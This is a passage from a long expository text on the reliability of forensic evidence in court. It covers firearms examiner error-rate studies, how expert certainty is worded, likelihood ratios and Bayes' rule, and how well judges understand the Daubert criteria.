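*Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, a more recent study by Max Guyll and colleagues, found the same pattern. The 228 examiners it tested were right in more than 99 percent of their conclusive answers. When inconclusive answers were included, examiners correctly identified 93.4 percent of the same-gun pairs but eliminated only 63.5 percent of the different-gun pairs.

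To test consistency, researchers in the second Ames study also sent some examiners the same samples again under new labels, and sent others samples that a colleague had already judged. The researchers considered the agreement satisfactory because it was higher than chance. *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (Dorfman and Valliant, 2022) called it mediocre.

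If two examiners ignored the evidence and each randomly called 65 percent of the pairs inconclusive and eliminated the rest, they would still agree about 55 percent of the time. Experts whose testimony can send someone to prison should do much better than chance.

PCAST had asked for studies by people with no stake in the outcome, and the FBI has one. The journal version of the consistency results lists only FBI authors. It states that the Ames staff "declined authorship and individual acknowledgment" but gives no reason.

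### Volunteers and missing answers

All the examiners in the Ames studies were volunteers, and they may have been more confident or skilled than those who did not volunteer. Many also dropped out. In the first study, 284 people enrolled but only 218 sent back answers.

If the 66 examiners who dropped out had misidentified the gun in 5 percent of their different-gun problems, they would have added 33 false matches and raised the overall false-match rate from 1.0 to 1.9 percent. They may have been busy, as some volunteers in the second study were, but the published figures don't show why they dropped out. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024) argues that every existing study has serious flaws.

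The samples may also have been easier to compare than some evidence in real cases. Crime-scene bullets can be crushed or fragmented, whereas the researchers collected theirs under controlled conditions. Police also search databases for similar cartridge cases, and a search through thousands can turn up a much closer lookalike from the wrong gun than researchers could find among a few dozen pistols.

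### Commercial proficiency tests

Since a few examiners make most of the mistakes, courts need a way to identify those examiners. Laboratories buy proficiency tests for this purpose, mostly from Collaborative Testing Services. In 2005, none of the 255 people who took its cartridge-case test got an answer wrong. A federal judge observed that this could mean either that the method was foolproof or that the test was "somewhat elementary".

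The company's president has acknowledged that customers prefer easy tests. That's understandable, because a defense lawyer can use a failed test against an examiner for years. But a test that everyone passes can't distinguish the five error-prone examiners in the first Ames study from the other 213. Some tests have been harder. In a program that began in 1978, laboratories misidentified the evidence 5.3 percent of the time in one test and 13.6 percent in another. Those figures are too old to describe examiners today.

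### The replies to PCAST

Koehler recounts that AFTE responded to PCAST by saying that "decades of validation and proficiency studies" had shown the method to be valid. Many of those studies used closed sets, and many of the proficiency tests were easy, so this long record is weaker evidence of validity than it seems.

The Department of Justice had better arguments. It said that no one can take an error rate from a few studies and apply it to every laboratory, examiner and case. It also pointed out that the studies leave out quality checks, such as having a second examiner verify the result. Baldwin and colleagues had told participants not to use these checks, and agreed that the checks might make laboratories more accurate than individual examiners.

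Both points are correct, but they don't show that the real error rate is low. If the studies can't show how often examiners are wrong in casework, prosecutors have lost their best evidence that the method is reliable, and Rule 702 puts the burden of proving reliability on them. A second examiner will catch some mistakes, and laboratories could measure how many by including verification in blind tests.

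### What the courts have allowed

Before 2005, American courts routinely let examiners testify that ammunition had been fired from a particular gun. That year, in *United States v. Green*, a federal judge in Massachusetts became the first to stop an examiner from claiming a match "to the exclusion of every other firearm in the world".

Other judges then tried different wording. In 2007 a judge in Georgia let an examiner claim 100 percent certainty. In 2008 a judge in New York let an examiner say only that the gun was "more likely than not" the source. In 2013 a judge in New Mexico allowed "practical certainty" but rejected "reasonable degree of ballistic certainty" as nonsensical. None of these phrases came from a measured error rate, so the judges had little basis for choosing between them.

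In *United States v. Tibbs* (2019), a trial judge in Washington, D.C., went much further. After a hearing that lasted several days, the judge found that flaws in the existing studies limited their usefulness, and let the examiner say only that the gun could not be excluded as the source of a cartridge case. The judge wrote that anything stronger was "not presently supported by reliable principles and methods."

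Tibbs was a trial-court ruling, so it didn't bind other judges, though several followed it. Maryland's highest court took a similar position in *Abruquah v. State* (2023), which binds the state's trial judges. Examiners in Maryland may say whether the marks on a bullet are consistent with a gun, but not that the gun fired it. That same year, an Illinois judge used the old Frye test to exclude firearms comparison altogether.

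Federal appeals courts, meanwhile, in 2022 and 2023 upheld decisions to admit examiners' testimony. The amended Rule 702 took effect in December 2023, and the National Academies think it may require judges to examine firearms evidence more closely. Under the amended rule, a federal judge in Virginia admitted an examiner's testimony in *United States v. Graham* in February 2024. The judge required the examiner to follow the Justice Department's guidelines for testimony, which still allow examiners to identify a particular gun as the source of a bullet.

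Lawyers still dispute the studies. *Amicus Curiae Brief 1* (2025), filed in an Iowa appeal, cites Dorfman and Valliant's work on inconclusive answers and consistency. In Canada, the law professor Sara Gordon argues that courts have admitted firearms comparison for nearly a century largely on examiners' word, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Gordon on Gatekeeping Forensic Firearms Evidence in Canada* (2026).

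### Does the middle course make sense?

Tibbs and Abruquah are compromises in which the examiner may testify but may not identify a particular gun as the source. This limit has a basis in Rule 702, because a method can be reliable enough to answer one question but not another. It also stops examiners from claiming near-certainty, and it is easier for a judge to adopt than excluding evidence that courts have accepted for decades.

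The statement that a gun "cannot be excluded" is weaker than an identification, but it also has less support in the data. In the second Ames study, examiners identified the gun for 77 percent of the bullets it had fired and for 0.7 percent of the bullets it hadn't, so an identification was about 109 times as common when the gun was the right one. They failed to exclude the right gun 97 percent of the time, but they also failed to exclude the wrong gun 66 percent of the time, so "this gun cannot be excluded," taken literally, is very weak evidence.

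Testimony that a bullet is "consistent with" a gun may be no better. Examiners in the study could choose an inconclusive category for some agreement in the fine marks, but not enough for an identification. They chose it for 9.0 percent of the bullets from the right gun and 9.4 percent of those from the wrong one, so for bullets this partial agreement had no value as evidence.

An examiner limited by Tibbs to saying that a gun "cannot be excluded" may privately have made an identification, so the evidence can be stronger than the testimony. But the jury can't tell whether the phrase means a close match in the fine marks or just the same caliber and twist. The wording protects a defendant if jurors take it literally, but they may not.

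Judges have two options that are more coherent. A judge who doesn't trust the studies can let the examiner describe the class characteristics but not the fine marks, as a federal judge in Oregon ordered in 2020. If the judge does trust them, the court can admit the examiner's conclusion along with evidence of how often such conclusions are wrong.

A federal judge in Washington state came close to the second approach in *United States v. Cloud* (2021). If the examiner went beyond saying that the gun could not be excluded, the judge would tell the jury that only three studies met minimum standards, and that their false positive rates could be as high as one in 46, one in 200 and one in 67. Those rates are averages, and examiners differ widely. The jury should therefore also hear how the testifying examiner did on a difficult test, though few examiners will have taken one as long as laboratories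 keep buying easy tests.

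## How experts state certainty

In every forensic method, examiners must describe a degree of resemblance in words, and jurors must decide from those words how much weight to give it. The traditional phrases serve jurors badly because they express the examiner's confidence without the data that would justify it. The wording that judges have imposed on firearms examiners is one response to this problem.

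| Phrase | What a juror is likely to understand | What the expert would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| "Match" | The two items came from the same source | How many other sources would look the same, and how often examiners declare false matches |
| "To the exclusion of all others" | Nobody and nothing else could have left the trace | That no other possible source has the same features |
| "To a reasonable degree of scientific certainty" | Scientists would regard the point as proved | An agreed threshold for certainty, which doesn't exist |
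| "Consistent with" | The evidence points to the defendant | What share of other people or objects would also be consistent |
| "I have never seen two alike" | Lookalikes are extremely rare | The results of many comparisons between sources known to be different |

A "match" also depends on how closely the examiner looks. The National Academies point out that two fingerprints that agree at six points might disagree if the examiner checked ten more. They also quote the legal scholar Margaret Berger, who compared forensic matches with eyewitness testimony about a yellow jacket. Jurors who hear that the robber and the defendant both wore yellow jackets know that other people own them too. But jurors don't know how common particular hair features or bullet scratches are, so the expert has to tell them.

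In 2019, the American Statistical Association advised experts not to name a specific person or object as the source of the evidence. It wanted them to tell the jury that others might share the same features, and to say when they had no data on how many.

### Reasonable scientific certainty

Scientists rarely use the phrase "reasonable scientific certainty" outside court. The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Use of the Term "Reasonable Scientific Certainty"* (2016) traces its use with scientific evidence to a 1935 Illinois case, in which a lawyer asked a witness whether he could determine with such certainty why a boat had capsized. In 1969 a federal appeals court wrote that judges should generally admit an expert who claimed such certainty, but the court did not explain what the phrase meant. Similar wording about medical opinions was older, and by 1970 it appeared in the case law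 of 48 states, according to research for the federal rule-makers described in minutes posted by the U.S. Courts.

In a 2005 bite-mark case, a federal appeals court took the phrase to mean only "more likely than not," or anything above 50 percent. The commission thought jurors were more likely to take it to mean 95 percent certainty, or even proof beyond a reasonable doubt. An expert who is 60 percent sure could therefore use the phrase honestly and help convict someone.

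In March 2016, 86 percent of the members of the National Commission on Forensic Science voted to abandon the phrase "reasonable scientific certainty." That September, in the Department of Justice's *Recommendations of the National Commission on Forensic Science* (2016), Attorney General Loretta Lynch told federal prosecutors to stop using it unless a judge or the law required it, and told the department's laboratories to make sure their examiners had stopped too. Some judges did require it. The committee note to the 2023 amendment of Rule 702 now advises forensic experts not to claim absolute certainty or reasonable scientific certainty if their method is subjective, except where the law itself requires an opinion to a particular degree of certainty.

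Daniel Capra, the reporter who drafts the rules committee's proposals, also wrote a stronger provision that would have barred any expert from overstating a conclusion. He writes in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that his digest of cases showed forensic experts overstating their conclusions in about 25 percent of reported federal criminal cases. Some members worried that judges would end up editing testimony word by word, ruling on whether an accident expert could say "definitely." The Justice Department argued that the provision was unnecessary because it was already writing language rules for its own examiners. The committee dropped the provision and settled for the change that has judges ask whether the opinion reflects a reliable application of the method.

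### The Justice Department's "source identification"

The department's rules cover 14 disciplines. The version for firearms, the Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Firearms/Toolmarks Discipline* (2023), forbids examiners to do the following:

- call a mark unique, or claim to have "individualized" it;
- claim an identification to the exclusion of all other sources;
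- claim 100 percent certainty, reasonable scientific certainty or a zero error rate;
- give a numerical probability without relevant data;
- cite the number of examinations they have done as a direct measure of accuracy.

These bans would have stopped much of the testimony found faulty in the FBI's hair audit. But an examiner may still announce a "source identification," a conclusion that two marks came from the same source. The rules define this as the examiner's opinion that the probability of different sources is "so small that it is negligible." They also state that no statistical measurement supports the opinion.

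Ted Hunt defended the term on the department's behalf at the committee's May 2019 meeting. He argued that an examiner draws an inference from training and a record of correct identifications, without claiming to be infallible. Rule 702 accepts experience as a basis for expertise, and studies of fingerprints and toolmarks had found error rates of about 1 percent. So an examiner could name the source and be right nearly every time.

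Judge David Campbell asked how an examiner could say that a mark came from the defendant without also saying that it didn't come from anyone else. He also asked what an examiner should tell a defense lawyer who asked whether any of 200 other people could have left the print. Hunt acknowledged that the department had no specific guidance for cross-examination. Joe Cecil, who was leading work on the federal judges' scientific handbook, accused the department of "rhetorical chicanery." Capra later wrote that he had heard the difference between a "source identification" and a "match" explained at four meetings and had never understood it.

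People often say that something is true while accepting that they might be wrong, and Hunt made the coherent point that an examiner can do the same. But if that is all the term means, the jury needs to know how often such examiners are wrong, and the rules don't require examiners to volunteer that information. Hunt also compared examiners to the engineer in *Kumho Tire*, which was a poor comparison because the Supreme Court had upheld the exclusion of that engineer's testimony.

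The rules also apply in few trials. They bind only the department's own examiners, and state laboratories do much of the forensic work even in federal cases. One judge on the committee said that in 11 years of criminal trials, the only federal experts he had seen were specialists in cell-tower data. Defendants can't enforce the rules either, because the rules carry a disclaimer that they create no legal rights. A judge can make them binding by court order, as a U.S. District Court judge did in *US v. Graham* (2024). The department says on its web page *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports* that it has reviewed the 2023 amendment and concluded that its rules need no changes.

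### Likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

Many statisticians and forensic scientists want experts to stop naming the source of the evidence and instead report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the findings are if one proposition is true than if a competing one is true. The figure of about 109 for bullet identifications in the second Ames study was a likelihood ratio.

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, shows how such a ratio should change a juror's mind:

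odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In symbols, with S for "the trace came from the suspect," N for "it came from someone else" and E for the findings:

P(S | E) / P(N | E) = [P(S) / P(N)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | N)]

The vertical bar means "given." Suppose a juror starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the suspect's gun fired the bullet, or odds of 1 to 4. An identification with a ratio of 109 raises the odds to about 27 to 1, a probability of 96 percent. The juror has to supply the starting odds, because they depend on the motive, the alibi and everything else in the case, and the firearms examiner has no special knowledge of those things.

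P(E | N) is the chance of a match if the suspect is not the source, and P(N | E) is the chance that the suspect is not the source if there is a match. Confusing the two is called transposing the conditional, or the prosecutor's fallacy. The prosecutor at Santae Tribble's trial put the odds that the hair was someone else's at one in 10 million. That conclusion would not have followed even if a real study had shown that only one person in 10 million had such hair.

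In an example reported by the mathematics magazine Plus, the statistician Philip Dawid explained why a DNA match probability alone can't show that a defendant is guilty. In a country of 40 million people, a DNA profile that one person in 10 million shares will belong to about four people, one of whom is the culprit. If the match is the only evidence against a defendant, the chance that he is not the source is about three in four. Other evidence could change that chance completely.

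### When the laboratory is the weak point

DNA analysts can calculate the chance that an unrelated person shares a profile, and the answer is often one in a billion or less. But a laboratory can also report a false match because somebody switched two tubes, contaminated a sample or misread the results. In 2003 William Thompson, Franco Taroni and Colin Aitken showed how to put both risks into one ratio. If the laboratory always reports a true match, the formula is:

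likelihood ratio = 1 / [c + f × (1 − c)]

Here c is the chance of a coincidental match, and f is the laboratory's false positive rate. Suppose c is one in a billion and f is one in a thousand. The denominator is then almost exactly one in a thousand, so the ratio is about 1,000, and c has almost no effect on it.

Suppose police found the suspect by searching a database and have little else against him, so the odds that he is the source are 1 to 10,000 before the DNA evidence. With a false positive rate of one in 1,000, a reported match multiplies those odds by about 1,000, giving 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9 percent. A juror who heard only the one-in-a-billion chance of a coincidental match would calculate odds of 100,000 to 1 that the suspect was the source. Making the DNA test a thousand times more discriminating would leave the probability at about 9 percent, while cutting the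 false positive rate to one in 10,000 would raise it to about 50 percent.

The result depends heavily on the other evidence. If that evidence already puts the odds that the suspect is the source at 2 to 1, the same report raises them to 2,000 to 1.

A laboratory's general error rate isn't the chance of a false match in a particular case. In a database search, for example, analysts usually tested the suspect's sample at a different time from the crime-scene sample, so they are unlikely to have swapped the two. Retesting the evidence also lowers that chance, but a second test will repeat the first one's mistake if the contamination happened before the sample was divided, or if both analysts misinterpret the same data.

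Such a misinterpretation helped convict Timothy Durham in 1993. An Oklahoma jury found him guilty of raping an 11-year-old girl, although 11 witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had failed to separate all of the girl's DNA from the rapist's and mistook the mixture for one man's profile, which happened to match Durham's. He was sentenced to 3,000 years and spent about four years in prison before better tests cleared him.

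### The European guideline

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, or ENFSI, adopted likelihood ratios as its standard for evaluating evidence in court. The *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015) applies to every forensic discipline and sets four requirements:

1. *Balance.* The expert must consider at least two competing accounts, usually the prosecution's and the defense's.
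2. *Logic.* The expert must give the probability of the findings under each account, and not the probability of the accounts themselves.
3. *Robustness.* The opinion must stand up to cross-examination and rest on data and on knowledge of that type of trace.
4. *Transparency.* Others must be able to follow how the expert got from the findings to the conclusion.

Balance can change what a finding means. Suppose an examiner finds two rare fibers on a victim and can't distinguish them from the fibers of the suspect's jacket. If the jacket sheds heavily and the alleged struggle should have left dozens of fibers, finding only two may support the defense, even though the match sounds incriminating. An examiner who reports only the match will mislead the jury, even though the report is true.

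Under the guideline, experts should also estimate the probabilities before they examine the evidence, which makes it harder to adjust the estimates to fit the result. They may then report the ratio as a number or in words. On ENFSI's sample scale, a ratio between 100 and 1,000 is "moderately strong support," and only a ratio of a million or more is "extremely strong."

The Justice Department's definition of a source identification also uses the words "extremely strong support." Yet the average ratio of 109 for bullets in the second Ames study would barely count as "moderately strong" in Europe. The researchers chose difficult bullets, and an especially clear pair of marks may warrant a much higher ratio, but examiners have no data showing how much higher.

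The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes the goal as full adoption by nearly sixty European laboratories. The institute had used likelihood ratios for all its work since 2010. In the United States, the National Academies cite the forensic scientist Geoffrey Morrison and the law professor David Kaye, among others, as preferring ratios to source identifications. Morrison prefers ratios calculated from measurements and a statistical model, which other people can test on samples with known answers.

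### R v T

The best-known judicial attack on likelihood ratios came from England. The police had found shoe marks at a murder scene and a pair of Nike trainers at the home of a man the courts called T. At his trial, a footwear examiner named Ryder told the jury there was "a moderate degree of scientific evidence" that the trainers had made the marks, according to Kaye's *If the Shoe Fits, You Must Not Calculate It (Part I)* (2012).

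Ryder had reached the word "moderate" by calculation. He assigned ratios of 5 to the sole pattern, 10 to the size, 2 to the wear and 1 to the damage, and multiplied them to get 100. StatsChat (2011), a statisticians' blog, explains that he didn't tell the court about the calculation. The Open University also notes that the marks showed damage that the trainers didn't have. This should have counted in T's favor, with a ratio below 1, but Ryder treated it as neutral by giving it a ratio of 1.

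In 2010 the Court of Appeal overturned T's conviction. It held that the data on footwear were too unreliable for an expert to use mathematical formulas. According to the case digest *T, Regina v*, an examiner could say whether a shoe could have made a mark, but would have to present any further opinion as a subjective view based on experience and avoid the word "scientific."

The court had reason to worry about the data. Ryder gave the pattern a value of 5 by assuming that about one shoe in five had it. If the true figure among likely suspects had been one in 50, the total would have been 1,000 instead of 100. T's lawyers couldn't challenge that assumption at trial because they didn't know about it.

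The ruling dismayed forensic scientists. *Evidence evaluation* (2011), a reply by Charles Berger and colleagues, warned that parts of the judgment could harm forensic science and restated the principles behind likelihood ratios. Their argument is stronger on one central point. An examiner who relies on experience still needs some idea of how common the shoe is, or his opinion is worthless. Forbidding the calculation leaves the bad data in place and makes it harder to find. The court would have done better to require Ryder to show his figures.

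The ruling did not apply to DNA statistics, because DNA analysts have good data, so it was narrower than the English ban on Bayes' rule that some commentators announced. English judges remained wary of verbal scales. In *R v Dlugosz, R v Pickering & R v MDS* (2013), the Court of Appeal repeated an earlier warning that the scale of phrases used for handwriting, fibers and footwear had no numerical basis.

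English forensic practice has since moved closer to ENFSI's. In guidance supporting the second version of its code of practice, the Forensic Science Regulator tells experts to weigh their findings against at least two competing propositions and typically to express the result as a likelihood ratio, in numbers or words. The guidance leaves only a limited role for unqualified statements about a source.

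### Whose ratio is it?

Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at NIST, raised a more basic objection in 2017. In Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is the decision maker's own, and the rule gives no justification for a juror to use an expert's ratio instead. An expert's ratio depends on the expert's choice of data, model and assumptions, so two competent experts can give different ratios for the same evidence. Lund and Iyer wanted experts to show how much the ratio changes under other reasonable assumptions.

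Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*, replied that nobody expects jurors to accept an expert's ratio without question, and that lawyers can explore its basis in court. That answers the philosophical point better than the practical one, because few defense lawyers can cross-examine an expert on a statistical model. A range of ratios would therefore help jurors who otherwise have only one number to consider. The ENFSI guideline already asks experts to consider testing how much their ratios change with different probabilities.

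Sallavaci asks in *Algorithms on Trial* (2025) whether reporting evidence as a likelihood ratio infringes the presumption of innocence. The main difficulty is choosing the starting odds. The law tells jurors to presume innocence but doesn't give them a number to start from, and if they started from zero, no evidence could change their minds. An expert who reports only the ratio at least leaves that choice to the jury.

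### What jurors make of the wording

A likelihood ratio is useful in court only if jurors understand it. In 2013 Kristy Martire and colleagues asked 494 students and online volunteers to read a summary of a theft trial. The prosecution's expert expressed the strength of the evidence, which was low, moderate or high, in either words or numbers. Participants adjusted their beliefs much less than Bayes' rule requires. When the expert said in words that the evidence gave weak support for guilt, participants tended to become *less* convinced of the defendant's guilt.

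Martire's team called this the weak evidence effect, and found it again in a second experiment with 411 people. One likely explanation is that jurors expect a prosecutor to bring strong evidence, so they hear "weak support" as an admission that the case is poor. In a further experiment with 404 people, the team tried numbers, words, a table and a visual scale. Numbers conveyed the expert's meaning best and were the most resistant to the effect. This is a problem for the English approach in *R v T*, which limits footwear examiners to words.

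Jurors can misjudge evidence even when experts use numbers. In another mock-jury experiment, experts described the strength of DNA and shoeprint evidence using the chance of a random match, a likelihood ratio, or a verbal equivalent. Jurors were more willing to convict on stronger DNA evidence in all three formats. With shoeprints, they noticed the difference in strength only when they heard the chance of a random match. Many also made mistakes such as the prosecutor's fallacy.

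In 2020, Brandon Garrett, William Crozier and Rebecca Grady had 897 online participants read testimony about either a fingerprint or a voice comparison, some of it qualified with an error rate or a likelihood ratio. Reading an error rate made participants less willing to convict on a fingerprint, but it had no such effect for voice comparisons, which they already distrusted. This supports the advice in the Rule 702 note that judges should ask for an error rate, since it had more effect on the evidence that participants initially trusted more.

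All these experiments used written summaries, and the participants didn't deliberate together or hear a lawyer challenge the expert. Some experiments measured whether stronger evidence produced more guilty votes, while others measured whether people updated their beliefs correctly. A recent review, *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, concluded that the existing research doesn't answer that question.

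## What judges understand of the criteria they apply

An error rate can help a jury only if the judge asks for one and understands the answer. The Supreme Court assumed in Daubert that judges could do this. Judge Alex Kozinski, who wrote the Ninth Circuit's opinion after the Supreme Court sent the Bendectin case back, was less confident. In a passage quoted in *When Law Calls, Does Science Answer?*, he called judges "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses." Researchers have since tested judges with surveys and experiments, and the results mostly support his view.

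### A survey of 400 judges

*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a nationally representative random sample of 400 state court judges. The researchers asked the judges how they would apply Daubert's criteria, then scored whether their answers showed that they understood the scientific meaning of each criterion.

About 5 percent of the judges, roughly 20 people, clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to a test that could prove it wrong. A bite-mark examiner who blames every mismatch on stretched skin, for example, makes his claim unfalsifiable. About 4 percent clearly understood error rates. The judges did far better on peer review and general acceptance, which take less scientific knowledge to explain.

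The judges strongly supported their role as gatekeepers, whichever test their state used. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* reports that 52 percent thought their education had prepared them for this role. At least 47 percent of the judges therefore felt prepared without showing a clear grasp of falsifiability.

An interview may underestimate what judges can do in court. At a hearing, lawyers and experts can explain an error rate, and a judge who couldn't define the term over the telephone might follow the explanation. Some judges without a clear understanding probably had a rough idea. The answers are also 25 years old. But defining a concept is easier than noticing that a real study has violated it, so even the judges who scored well might have missed a flaw in an expert's research.

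### One study, with and without flaws

Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff gave judges that harder task in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (2000). Florida judges read about a lawsuit over sexual harassment at work, in which a social psychologist wanted to testify about her own experiment. She had studied how sexually suggestive material affected men's behavior toward women in the workplace. One of the researchers describes the design in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. The psychologist's experiment came in four versions:

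- a sound one;
- one with no control group, so nobody could tell how the men would have behaved without seeing the material;
- one with a confound, meaning that something besides the material could explain the result;
- one in which the experimenter's expectations could have influenced the result.

Some judges also read that a peer-reviewed journal had published the experiment, while others read that none had.

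Only 17 percent of the judges would have admitted the psychologist's testimony. Neither flaws in the research nor its publication made a difference to their decisions, so they were about as likely to reject good research as bad.

Some judges may have excluded the testimony for legal reasons, such as thinking that jurors didn't need a psychologist to understand harassment. Because so few judges admitted any version, a small effect of the flaws would also have been hard to detect. The judges also had no opposing lawyer to point out the missing control group.

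Lawyers might not have noticed the flaw, though. In a similar experiment published in 2009, Kovera and McAuliff found that a study's validity had no effect on whether attorneys would ask a judge to exclude it. This is a serious problem for a system that relies on one side's lawyer to challenge the other side's expert.

### What judges rely on instead

Judges who can't assess a method can still ask about an expert's credentials and experience, look up what other courts have done, and leave the rest to cross-examination. *What Do the Gatekeepers See?* (2021), based on interviews with 41 judges in a state that uses the Frye test, found that the judges often didn't understand a technique but were strongly influenced by its general reputation. They also gave weight to how well the expert communicated, including "showmanship", so Charles Smith would have done well with them.

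*United States v. Mallory* (Thapar, 2018), a federal appeal over handwriting testimony, involved a will in which Martin Fewlas, an Ohio man, had apparently left $2.2 million to his upstairs tenant. Larry Olson, a document examiner for the Internal Revenue Service, compared the signature on the will with about 91 known signatures and testified that it was "probably" not Fewlas's.

The Sixth Circuit upheld the decision to admit Olson's testimony, citing his 31 years of experience, his laboratory's accreditation, a colleague's verification of his opinion, and earlier rulings that had admitted similar experts. As evidence that the method was accurate, the court cited Olson's own account of various studies. Olson was probably right about the will, because one of the conspirators had confessed to forging the signature, but one correct answer is a poor test of the method, as it was with the bite-mark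 match to Ted Bundy.

In *United States v. Foust* (Kelly, 2021), the Tenth Circuit examined the evidence more closely and reached the same result. Justin Foust's company had billed an energy firm for work it never did, and Arthur Linville, a board-certified document examiner, concluded that Foust had forged an employee's signature on the invoices. Linville said examiners had an error rate below 1 percent, compared with 6.5 percent for laypeople. The judges weren't sure the study behind those numbers had tested whether examiners could identify a writer. They found his testimony on error rates and peer review "lacking," and he had conceded that his field's standards were "pretty basic."

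The judges upheld Linville's testimony anyway. Courts had long accepted handwriting comparison, and the judges treated his training, certification and opinions in hundreds of cases as some evidence that the method had been tested.

As in the arson cases, though, a verdict doesn't show whether the expert was right. Judicature's *Up to the Courts* quotes a judge who once asked an expert for his method's error rate. The expert said it was zero, because "in every case I've testified, the guy's been convicted." The reasoning in *Foust* is more careful but has a similar flaw.

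Linville had also said he preferred handwriting samples from within a year or two of the disputed document. Of the two he mainly relied on, one fell outside that range by two and a half months and the other by eight months. The Tenth Circuit left this problem to the jury, the kind of ruling the 2023 amendment to Rule 702 was meant to discourage.

Experience and credentials are some evidence of an expert's accuracy, but weaker evidence than judges tend to assume. The National Academies cite a review of 20 years of fingerprint proficiency tests, which found surprisingly high rates of false matches and concluded that "credentials and experience are often poor proxies for proficiency."

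### Did Daubert change anything?

If judges fall back on reputation and precedent under either test, it may not matter much whether a state uses Frye or Daubert. Cheng and Yoon (2005), in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, tested this by looking at how often defendants move cases from state to federal court, where Daubert applies. A defendant sued by someone from another state can often do this. If defendants expect Daubert to keep out more of the plaintiff's experts, they should move more cases out of a state while it uses Frye than after it adopts Daubert.

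Connecticut switched to Daubert in 1997, while neighboring New York kept Frye. Defendants moved 0.31 percent of Connecticut's injury and other tort cases to federal court in the three years before the switch and 0.30 percent in the three years after. In Brooklyn, Queens, Staten Island and Long Island, the rate rose from 0.57 to 0.70 percent over the same period. Connecticut's rate therefore fell relative to New York's, as expected if Daubert was stricter, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

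Cheng and Yoon then compared 16 states from 1994 to 2000 and estimated that adopting Daubert changed the rate by only about 0.005 percentage points. But the margin of error was about 0.17 points either way, and the average rate in Frye states was about 0.8 percent, so Daubert could have changed the rate by a fifth without the study detecting it.

Jurs and DeVito (2013), in *The Stricter Standard*, reanalyzed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that defendants moved more cases out of Frye states after the federal courts adopted Daubert, and fewer once a state had adopted it too. They also argued that Cheng and Yoon had miscounted cases and included data that hid the effect. Their result is more plausible, since defense lawyers had good reason to prefer a stricter test. But both studies measured how lawyers in civil cases expected judges to rule, not the rulings themselves.

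Daubert seems to have changed civil litigation more than the criminal cases in which most forensic evidence appears. Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill examined 399 federal civil opinions and concluded that judges had become stricter after Daubert. Jennifer Groscup and colleagues examined 693 criminal appeals and found no significant change in how often courts admitted experts. They also found that judges cited Daubert but seldom discussed its new criteria at length. Published opinions are an unrepresentative sample, because most rulings on experts never appear in one.

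Cheng and Yoon argued that *Daubert*'s real achievement was to make judges everywhere more aware of bad science. They recommended that reformers spend less effort on the wording of the test and more on educating judges. They also suggested stricter appellate review, which might have changed the result in *Foust*. The appeals court in that case called the evidence for reliability mixed and upheld the ruling partly because it could reverse only for an abuse of discretion.

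### Training and the reference manual

Researchers know little about whether training judges works. In *Judges and forensic science education*, Garrett, Gardner and colleagues (2021) surveyed 164 judges from 39 states about their background and training in forensic science. All of them had attended courses at the National Judicial College, so they were probably more interested in training than most judges. CSAFE, a forensic statistics center, says in its summary *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2025) that the effect of additional training on how judges view forensic evidence is unknown.

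The best evidence in favor of training comes from the Florida experiment. Judges with scientific training rated the sound study higher, and the confounded study lower, than untrained judges did. But nobody had assigned the training at random, and judges who seek out science courses may already have been better at evaluating studies. A convincing trial would send a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers to a course, then compare how well the two halves spot a missing control group.

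Judges also need reference material to consult when a case arrives. In Eckerd's thesis on gatekeeping in Oklahoma, judges valued scientific standards but said they lacked access to information about them. Federal judges have the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. The Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies released its fourth edition (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025) on December 31, 2025. According to the center's page for the manual, the new edition adds guides to eyewitness identification, computer science and artificial intelligence, and the center sends printed copies to federal judges.

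A judge can learn from the manual which questions to ask about a firearms study, and judges who rely on precedent need its warning about outdated rulings. But its guide to feature comparison leaves out hair, fiber, glass and shoeprint comparison, and the manual isn't written mainly for state judges.

Lawyers have also disputed whether the manual is neutral. Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, accuses the chapter on how science works of blaming nearly all scientific misconduct on manufacturers while ignoring the rise in retracted papers and the spread of poor journals. (It does praise the chapter for explaining preregistration, in which researchers publish their plans before collecting data.)

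Climate science also seems to have been disputed. The law firm Dechert lists it among the chapters of the manual's new edition, but the center's description of the new guides doesn't mention it, which suggests that the center has since removed it. These disputes matter because a judge who can't evaluate a field independently may adopt the manual's view of it.

### Court-appointed experts

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets judges appoint their own experts. The expert must share any findings with both sides, and either side can cross-examine the expert. This seems like an obvious solution when a judge has to choose between two hired experts and can't follow either.

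The best-known example comes from lawsuits in which thousands of women claimed that silicone breast implants had caused immune-system diseases. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was coordinating the federal cases, appointed a panel of four scientists from different fields. They spent about two years reviewing the research and reported in 1998 that it did not show that implants caused the diseases. The panel was slow and expensive, but its findings were useful in thousands of lawsuits.

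Few judges have followed Pointer's example. When Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed federal judges for the Federal Judicial Center in the early 1990s, only about one in five had ever appointed an expert, and many of those had done it just once. Most judges thought the two sides should present their own evidence and that appointments were for exceptional cases. They also had trouble finding neutral specialists and deciding who should pay them, and often didn't realize they needed help until the trial was close. Another worry is that jurors will treat the court's expert as the final authority, even if that expert is wrong.

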